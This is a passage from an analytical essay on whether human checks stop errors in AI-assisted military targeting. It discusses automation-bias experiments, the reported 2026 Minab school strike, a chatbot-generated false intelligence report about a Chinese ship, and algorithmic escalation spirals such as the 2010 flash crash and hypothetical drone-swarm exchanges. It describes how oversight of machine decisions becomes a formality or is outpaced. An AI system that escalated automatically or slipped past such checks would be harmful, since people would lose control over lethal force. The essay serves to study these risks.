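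In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

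Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. This is a sensible way to use advice, and it suggests that training can reduce automation bias. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of training, and the volunteers were students answering a 12-minute survey rather than tired officers with hundreds of targets to approve.

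Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure may be too high. They analysed 516 trials for cadets, which is close to the number of easier-round trials in which the design would have provided any AI advice. The total may therefore include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet, who then had no reason to change anything.

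Participants gave in far more often in Holbrook's experiments than at West Point. The tasks and samples differed, and Holbrook's robot presented its arguments with speech and gestures. But a likely reason is that the cadets could compare the advice with the aircraft in front of them, while Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked image again. If so, teaching officers to be sceptical will not help much unless they also receive separate evidence. The officers who rejected the false attack warning of November 1979 had satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty display.

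More reliable machines can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, even though it may come from a situation that the developers never tested.

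Superiors can also hollow out a check on purpose. If standing orders tell officers to accept a recommendation whenever the software is more than, say, 80 per cent confident, an officer who approves a wrong target is following the rules. Kahn and colleagues treat this as an organisational failure rather than automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on machines rather than from increasingly autonomous capabilities. The difference between over-reliance and autonomy may matter little for the risk of accidental war, because an officer who approves everything and a drone that attacks without approval would both let the same false target through.

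### Mistakes without a machine's advice

People also make dangerous mistakes on their own, so a human check is worth its delay only if it does better than the machine alone. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as it returned from a raid on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the crew had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile. The cruiser fired two missiles, and the second narrowly missed another F/A-18. Nobody died or suffered a major injury.

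The ship had been in the Red Sea for only seven days, and the Houthis had answered the first American strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Officials still insisted that the incident was preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

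In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy named a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" as one of the causes. Backup here means that other crew members speak up when they think someone is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg is therefore a poor argument for doing without double-checks, since the investigators found that a second person's objection was one of the things missing. It does show that people in the same room need reliable equipment, practice together and the confidence to contradict a superior within seconds if they are to check each other effectively.

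The damage was also limited to two missiles, whereas a software fault that made ships mistake returning jets for missiles could have affected every ship running the same program.

### When a machine makes the better check

In some cases a machine's check would have been better than a person's. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. If the crew had needed the system's confirmation before firing, the airliner would not have been shot down.

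Machines are also better when the question is narrow and the deadline very short. The American C-RAM system protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It tracks friendly aircraft and automatically blocks fire around each one, more precisely than a person could. A person still confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre thought this combination close to ideal, but accepted that a large enough attack could overwhelm the operator.

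A person is still more useful when the decision depends on circumstances outside the machine's data. Software can learn to recognise a mortar round from thousands of examples, and engineers can measure how often it is wrong, but nobody has a comparable set of examples for the first minutes of a war between nuclear powers. Petrov had to judge whether five missiles made a plausible surprise attack, which a better sensor could not have settled.

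An automated check that replaces a human one still needs independent evidence. In March 2003, the Patriot's radio for identifying friendly aircraft relied on a separate signal. If the radio had worked, it could have saved the Tornado's crew even if the operator had trusted the computer completely.

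## Two cases from the 2026 Iran war: the Minab school and the Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. American records listed the school as a naval facility. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. People were formally in charge both times, and if Altmann and Sauer's reasoning about speed applies to such decisions, haste should help explain why human checks didn't stop each error early.

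### How a school stayed on the target list

The error at Minab began years before the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces it to an outdated record. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old.

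The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and an automated replacement is years behind schedule. The GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Under American doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian targets. Target vetting, an optional further step, tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted them in this stricter sense. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a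 new campaign.

The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, puts the toll at more than 150 people, mostly children. The two figures count different groups, so both could be right. American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

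### What is known of the software's part

American forces planned the first day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir. At the time, Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic.

Accounts differ on what the often-quoted figure of 1,000 targets refers to. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that American forces struck 1,000 targets that day in a barrage that Maven made possible. These figures are not good evidence that officers approved whatever Maven proposed. If both were exact, people would have rejected almost none of its suggestions, but they may be the same round number, reported loosely.

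It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school. The software may have recommended the building because the database listed it as a naval facility, in which case it repeated a human error. Or planners may have picked the building from the same database and used Maven only to organise the strikes. According to Newsweek's summary, press reports citing American officials blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

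Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*. Both companies have an obvious interest in these answers, though Palantir's denial fits the Los Angeles Times's account, in which the false information came from a government database. Even so, software that works as designed can be dangerous if it presents a seven-year-old record without a warning about its age.

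### Whether speed defeated the check at Minab

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but analysts can spend longer than that on each target because several can work at once and they can start before the war does. If each target needed half an hour, a thousand would take 500 hours, or about one week for 13 analysts. They could have done this work in advance, because the United States chose when to attack and a building does not move. Even if Maven produced the whole list on the day of the attack, 21 people working around the clock could have given each target half an hour.

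More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check other evidence. An officer who spent an hour rereading the database entry would still have seen the site listed as a naval facility. A recent satellite picture or the analyst's note from 2019 might have exposed the mistake in a minute.

It therefore matters whether anyone vetted the target. If analysts vetted and approved it, a deliberate human check failed, probably because it relied on the same old data. If commanders skipped the vetting, they may have done so because of the number of targets, in which case speed would be part of the cause.

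Speed may have done more harm by increasing the number of strikes than by reducing the time available for each one. Suppose that one target record in 200 is dangerously out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets will hit 0.5 wrong ones on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit five. Suppose also that commanders need 12 hours to learn of a mistake and order a recheck. In that time, a force striking 100 targets a day will strike another 50, and one striking 1,000 a day will strike another 500. Scharre's concept of damage potential applies here too, although the fault is in a shared database instead of a weapon.

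Much of the weakness had causes other than haste. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

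The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and warned that human review was underfunded. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Crow, Warren and other members of Congress complained that the Pentagon's effort to limit civilian harm had lost key staff and leaders, and that the Army had halted funding for a data platform and for training in civilian protection. It is not known whether any of the lost staff would have looked at the building in Minab.

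Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their conclusion more than their reason for it, since the person who approved the strike may have had plenty of time and still lacked the one fact that mattered.

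According to Keating, Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This should help only if the software compares the database with newer or separate evidence. Some targeting experts want an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag contradictions for a person to examine. This could be a better check than a tired officer with a long list, if the public map is up to date.

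Minab is weak evidence for the 2017 argument because the war had begun by choice, the attack on the building was deliberate, and no opposing algorithm was involved. The strike is better evidence that a human check can be little more than a formality. The same kind of error could be more dangerous in a war between nuclear powers. If an old record listed a nuclear command bunker as an ordinary headquarters, the attacker could threaten the enemy's nuclear forces without knowing it.

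### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN made the false report about the ship public on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells their account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces, gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and produced the conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

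The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, when they learned that the analyst had used AI and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

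This account comes entirely from anonymous sources, and fewer of them support the most dramatic details than some retellings suggest. Ynet attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four of CNN's sources, but CNN's original wording, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), is more careful.

| Point | Support in CNN's reporting |
|---|---|
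| American forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unclear |

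Officials evidently concluded that the chatbot was wrong, but outsiders cannot tell how bad the mistake was without knowing what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented a threat, or it may have misread industrial equipment that an experienced analyst could also have found suspicious.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the regional headquarters that supplied the information, did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

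Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for the relevant inspectors general to investigate both the ship and Minab. Their letter, as quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to "potential AI-hallucination". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. All three senators hold senior positions on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, but they cited public reports and offered no new evidence, so their letter does not confirm CNN's account.

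### A second source that was not independent

Analysts normally guard against such errors by comparing sources and telling commanders how uncertain the result is. In this case the chatbot did the comparing. It had interpreted both the public information and the secret intercepts, so the two were not independent evidence of nuclear components, though a reader of the report could have believed they were.

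The second use of AI made the error harder to notice. Schuler (2026) suggests in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander who was told that the analysis came from a chatbot might have asked who had checked it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a programme on war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been poor intelligence officers who did not explain, or even question, where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN's account does not establish exactly how the analyst used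 the chatbot, so nobody outside the command can say whether the analyst overlooked contrary evidence or never had any.

### Why the check came so late

No known fact required officials to hurry. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 156 kilometres in six hours, and aircraft can follow it while officials reread a manifest. Officials would have had a deadline if the ship was about to enter a port where American forces could not reach it, which is possible because CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

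Pressure to adopt AI quickly is a more likely cause than pressure to intercept the ship quickly. Officials say rapid adoption is needed to speed up battlefield decisions and avoid falling behind China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Hegseth's January strategy aimed to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading AI models. Different parts of the government used different tools under different safety rules, and Schuler notes that they had no single standard for verifying AI output. An analyst could therefore circulate a chatbot's conclusion without breaking any shared rule for checking it.

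Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said in August that faster intelligence work with AI allowed missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). He also warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. An analyst in his command had already circulated a false report without any enemy involvement.

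Chinese commentators blamed speed more directly. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before verification. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, also quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called for the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Their explanation is similar to Altmann and Sauer's, but neither gave evidence that the analyst or the commanders had been in a hurry.

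A slower process would very probably have caught the error in the ship report earlier. Officials found it once they examined the basis for the report, and they could have done so before any aircraft took off. At Minab, by contrast, a careful reader of the official database could have found nothing wrong.

The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst found the error, but according to CNN's wording, officials found it when they looked into the analyst's report. The difference matters because people often miss their own mistakes, and in CNN's account someone other than the report's author caught this one.

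It is not known why those officials looked at the intelligence. If a rule required them to review it before any boarding, the late check was a working safeguard. If one of them just happened to become suspicious, the operation was stopped by chance and might otherwise have gone ahead. The timing resembles the alarms of June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines before officers had finished checking the warning. Aircraft can turn back, and officials stopped the operation before the one step they could not have undone, putting armed Americans on a Chinese ship. CNN's account offers one anonymous source's opinion on whether a boarding would have led to war.

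The ship incident comes closer than Minab to the danger that Altmann and Sauer described, because a false belief brought one nuclear power close to using force against another's ship. It still differs from their scenario in that it involved no autonomous weapon or opposing algorithm, people had time to think, and, most importantly, a human check worked. The incident is evidence that armed forces can delay a check until it is almost too late, but not that they have discarded it.

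The failure rate of such checks is unknown. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. The senators asked investigators to find out whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. News stories about false reports that officials caught may not show how often checks fail, because undetected false reports may remain in the files as ordinary intelligence.

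## What happens when opposing algorithms react to each other

In both the Minab strike and the Chinese ship incident, the errors came from one country's people and software, with no opposing algorithm involved. Altmann and Sauer's third premise concerns mistakes that neither side would make alone. Each side's software may pass every test and still start a fight when it interacts with the other's, because each system's response becomes the other's next input.

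### Why testing one side is not enough

Neither side can test its software against the other's. Scharre pointed out that rivals have good reason to keep their algorithms secret, because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. If a swarm always scatters when something flies within 50 metres, an enemy can break it up with a few cheap decoys. Sharing the software would make an encounter more predictable but also make each side easier to beat.

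There are also far too many possible encounters to test. If each side moves ten times and has ten options for each move, there are 10^20 possible sequences. A simulator that played a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to play them all.

Engineers can build stand-ins for the enemy's software and run their own against them in a wide sample of situations, which should expose many faults. Altmann and Sauer therefore overstated their case when they wrote that interactions between opposing systems could not be tested or trained for beforehand. But a stand-in is only as good as its designers' guess about the enemy, and every update to either side's software changes how the two interact. If each side has five versions in service, there are 25 possible pairings, and neither side can test any of them using both real programs.

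### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accidents" for failures that arise from how a system's parts interact. A system is prone to them if it is complex, so that seemingly unrelated parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to step in.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, but its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find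 the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open.

Each fault at Three Mile Island was simple, and engineers could have prevented any one of them if they had thought of it. Everybody there also wanted the plant to be safe, whereas in war, Scharre argued, the enemy looks for the combinations of events that the designers missed, and may feed the system false data to produce them.

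Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, but the same is true of anything that has some chance of failing and is used for long enough. How often accidents happen matters more, and nuclear plants and airliners have become much safer because engineers studied earlier accidents. Two hostile armed forces would find this harder because neither would hand over its data for a joint investigation, so each could study only its own side of what had happened.

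### When both sides keep learning

Software that adapts to its opponent adds another source of surprise. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who meet again and again, each choosing among 50 moves. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player gives every move *i* a score *Q*, and chooses that move with probability

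exp(β*Q*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β*Q*ₖ).

A higher score makes a move more likely, and β sets how strongly the player favours the best-scoring moves. After each round the player updates the score:

new *Q*ᵢ = (1 − α) × old *Q*ᵢ + what move *i* earns against the opponent's current strategy.

The number α is the rate at which the player forgets past rounds. At α = 1 the player remembers only the latest round, and at α = 0 the player remembers all rounds equally.

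When one player's gain was close to the other's loss and memories were short, both players settled on fixed strategies. When memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated, they often never settled. Their strategies cycled or became chaotic, with tiny differences at the start growing until nobody could predict the course of play. Long quiet periods gave way to bursts of rapid change. In the most chaotic example, a move could be very unlikely for a long time and then suddenly become a favourite. An intelligence officer who had watched such an opponent for months would have learned little about its next move.

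Two governments in a crisis compete but share an interest in avoiding war, so their payoffs are only partly opposed. Two swarms fighting over an airfield are close to a pure contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The difference matters because Galla and Farmer found the most complicated behaviour when payoffs were moderately opposed and memories were long, though they said they did not understand why.

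In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the model to more players and found that the range of conditions in which play settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. In pure contests between two players, chaos appeared only as forgetting became negligible, but with three or more it appeared over a wider range. Letting the players adjust how fast they learn does not always prevent chaos, as *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) proves for a model in which many users choose between two routes.

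These results lend only limited support to the 2017 argument. The models describe long series of repeated encounters, so they apply better to weeks of contact, with both sides retraining their software, than to the first half-second of a clash. A player whose strategy never settles may also just keep switching tactics without becoming more violent. And opposing programs can escalate uncontrollably without any learning. In the best-known civilian case, each program followed a single fixed rule.

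### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Eisen (2011) watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's price. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

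Both rules make sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Both rules would also have passed a test against a rival with a fixed price. If the rival charged $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook would charge $127.06, and neither price would change after that.

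The two pricing rules together never settled on a stable price, because each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, an increase of almost 27 per cent. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the higher of the two prices at the start as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds multiply that by about 10.8, giving the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day someone evidently noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23, followed by bordeebook's to $134.97. Starting from $134.97, the price would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

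The same arithmetic applies to any exchange in which each side responds in proportion to the other's last move. Suppose A answers each move by B with *a* times the force, and B answers each move by A with *b* times the force. After *n* rounds, the force has changed by a factor of (*a* × *b*)ⁿ, so it grows if *a* × *b* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

| A's factor | B's factor | Product | Force after ten rounds, starting from 1 |
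|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.268 | 10.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

In the row with factors of 1.5 and 0.8, B always hits back more weakly than A hit it, but the fighting still grows. One side's restraint stops this growth only if it outweighs the other side's excess. The row with two factors of 1.1 could describe sides that both intend to reply with equal force but overestimate the blow they received by 10 per cent.

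Neither side can calculate the product of the two response factors, because each knows only its own. But a side can still make escalation less likely by never replying with more than half of what it received. The product will then stay below 1 against any opponent that replies with less than double. This partly answers the objection that nobody can test against secret software, but a force that limits its replies this way may lose the fight if the attack is real.

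Speed determines whether anyone can intervene, although it doesn't affect whether growth occurs. Fifty-one rounds took weeks at Amazon's pace, but would take about ten seconds if each lasted a fifth of a second.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

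In Scharre's summary of those findings, the crash began when an automated program completed a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Its users could have set it to account for price and time, but did not. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then reacted to the sale and to each other. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how such programs pass unwanted holdings around like a "hot potato". This trading makes the market look full of willing buyers, so slower participants sell too, and the price falls further.

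The sale involved E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. According to *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020), which takes its chronology from the official report, the contracts fell about 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. The last drop was much faster. Terrence Duffy, who headed the company that owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contracts trade, described it to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

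At 2:45:27 the price was just under 1,070 points, and several sellers pushed it down to 1,062. That activated a stop order, a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, for 150 contracts. Filling it took the price to 1,060.25, which activated more stop orders and lowered the price to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,056. There were more stop orders at lower prices. Altogether the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second.

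The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, as they did automatically whenever a chain of stop orders threatened to move this price by more than about 6 points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no further stop orders could take effect, and buyers had time to see that the contracts had become cheap. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen by more than 40 points.

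Duffy had an interest in praising his own exchange, but the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee added that five seconds might be too short if big news broke. The pause gave people time to find out that nothing outside the market justified the latest plunge, so it helped for the same reason a double-check helps with a false alarm. If there had been terrible news, buyers might have stayed away.

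Slowing trading on one exchange did not protect the others. At 2:46:10 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares of Accenture, a consulting firm. Orders then went to other exchanges that had no equivalent rule, Duffy said. At 2:47:54 a share in Accenture sold for one cent.

Altmann and Sauer wrote that circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities had suspended high-speed trading and stopped the avalanche. According to Duffy, however, the market-wide circuit breakers never tripped, because at that time of day they required a fall of 20 per cent. One exchange's own rule for one product stopped the fall instead. Regulators closed part of the gap that June, when they approved five-minute halts across all American markets for any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

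The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a CFTC official called that conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If so, the crash was not purely an accident, and it shows how an adversary can exploit programs that react predictably. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* notes that human investors joined in the selling. This made the crash worse, which shows that people who step into a fast exchange without understanding it can add to the damage.

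The new rules limited the damage, but algorithms continued to set each other off and cause small crashes. Scharre wrote in 2016 that a handful of circuit breakers tripped on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

### A glint of sunlight between two swarms

Altmann and Sauer applied this pattern to two swarms of armed drones that watch each other at close range during a crisis. The Pentagon had already demonstrated a large swarm in October 2016, when 103 small Perdix drones made decisions collectively and repaired their own formation.

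Suppose the swarms are 300 metres apart and their small missiles fly at 300 metres per second, so a missile takes one second to arrive. Suppose also that each side's software takes a tenth of a second to detect a launch and fire back. A false alarm could then unfold as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off one of B's drones |
| 0.1 seconds | A's software classifies the flash as a rocket launch and fires |
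| 0.2 seconds | B's software detects a real launch and fires back |
| 0.3 seconds | A's software detects B's missiles and fires again |
| 1.1 seconds | A's first missiles arrive |
| 1.2 seconds | B's first missiles arrive |

Only the first step is an error. After that, both programs respond correctly to real missiles. A supervisor who pressed a stop button after one second would be too late to prevent any of these launches. A's software cannot safely wait for more evidence either, because if the flash had been a launch, A's drones might have been destroyed while they waited.

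The cause of the exchange would also be hard to identify afterwards. A's records would show a flash followed a fifth of a second later by B's missiles, which is roughly what an attack by B would look like. An officer on A's side who checked them might conclude that the false alarm had been real, although B's missiles were a response to A's own shot.

Such errors can be very rare for each drone but still common across a swarm. If two sides each have 1,000 drones that check for launches ten times a second, the drones make about 1.7 billion checks a day in total. At one false detection per billion checks, a week-long standoff would produce about 12 false alarms on average.

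Better design could remove many of these errors. A reflection is visible only from certain angles, so the software could require two widely separated drones to detect the same flash before it fires. This would provide an independent check at machine speed. It would not help when one swarm turns sharply to avoid a flock of birds, because every sensor on the other side would correctly register the turn. The software could still misinterpret the turn, since each side's software would have to interpret manoeuvres by a program it had never encountered.

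### Where the comparison with markets fails

The most important difference between war and the market is that nobody can halt both sides of a battle at once, as an exchange halts its traders. A swarm that paused for five seconds while the other kept firing would be destroyed.

The losses from a missile strike are permanent, whereas nobody bought the book at $23.7 million and exchanges could cancel share trades after the crash.

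Other differences make a runaway exchange less likely in war, or at least shorter. A seller can change a price any number of times, but a drone that has fired its missiles has none left. If two swarms had 1,000 missiles each, and they took turns firing volleys that began with one missile and doubled each time, one swarm would run out on the eleventh volley. At one volley every tenth of a second, that would be one second after the first shot. This would end the fight, but only after one swarm had fired everything it had. Distance limits escalation better, because aircraft and missiles that need many minutes to reach their targets leave people time to act between rounds.

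Firing a weapon also requires authorisation. If a person must approve every reply, they can refuse at any moment, which sets that side's factor in the growth condition to zero and stops the exchange from growing, whatever the opponent's factor is. This constraint disappears only where commanders have authorised a machine to return fire on its own, and during a crisis many would have strong reasons not to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore goes too far in asserting that AI systems remove the human constraints that limited escalation in traditional warfare.

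They might also do the opposite. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine governments that program "red lines" into fleets of border drones and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. One side crosses a line, the other side's automatic reply crosses a more serious one, and the replies escalate. Leaders who want to loosen the rules again fear looking weak. The scenario is hypothetical and ends in a global war, and it offers no evidence that governments would program their forces this way. But it adds a mechanism that the Amazon case lacks, in which a small violation can trigger a large response that someone fixed in advance.

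No war on record has begun with a runaway exchange between algorithms, but this offers little reassurance because opposing autonomous weapons have rarely faced each other. Even in Ukraine, where both sides use drones in huge numbers, much of the autonomy is in navigation and in guiding a drone over the last stretch to its target. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) distinguishes this from letting the drone select and engage targets. A drone that steers itself into a target chosen by a person does not react to the other side's software in the way Altmann and Sauer feared. The market crashes are evidence that fast algorithms can trigger each other, but they cannot be used to estimate how often autonomous weapons would.

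### Cyber operations and automatic return fire

Physical limits on escalation are weaker in some existing kinds of conflict, such as cyber warfare. Attack software does not run out with use, and it can cross the world in a fraction of a second. When Work promised in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, he was willing to delegate authority in advance for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare".

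The risk of a spiral depends largely on what the software is allowed to do. A program that blocks hostile traffic or disconnects a computer sends nothing back, so its factor is zero and no spiral can start. A program that counterattacks whatever appears to be the source could start one. It could also hit the wrong country, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. No exchange of this kind between two states is publicly known, although states keep most of their cyber operations secret.

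Electronic warfare is closer to the learning models. If one side's jammer adapts to the other's radar during a flight, and the radar adapts to the jammer, two learning systems with partly opposed objectives interact thousands of times an hour and may never settle into a stable pattern. A change of frequency doesn't kill anyone, but a radar crew whose screens suddenly go blank in a crisis may take this for the start of an attack.

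Close-range defences are already allowed to fire without waiting for a person. Most of them shoot only at incoming missiles and shells, so two such systems facing each other across a border would have nothing to shoot at unless someone else fired first. Altmann and Sauer mentioned a more worrying kind, which automatically targets the source of incoming fire. If one of these mistook a false radar track for a shell and fired back, a similar battery on the other side would detect real shells and return fire, perhaps before the first had landed. If the shells took 30 seconds to arrive, a crew would have time to prevent the next round, but only if it knew that its own battery had fired first and by mistake.

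## Whether a mistaken clash would become a war

Two drone swarms that attack each other by mistake soon run out of missiles. A war follows only if somebody sends other forces into the fight. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war". Altmann and Sauer's fifth premise is therefore mainly a claim that leaders might respond to a mistaken clash by choosing a war that neither side had wanted.

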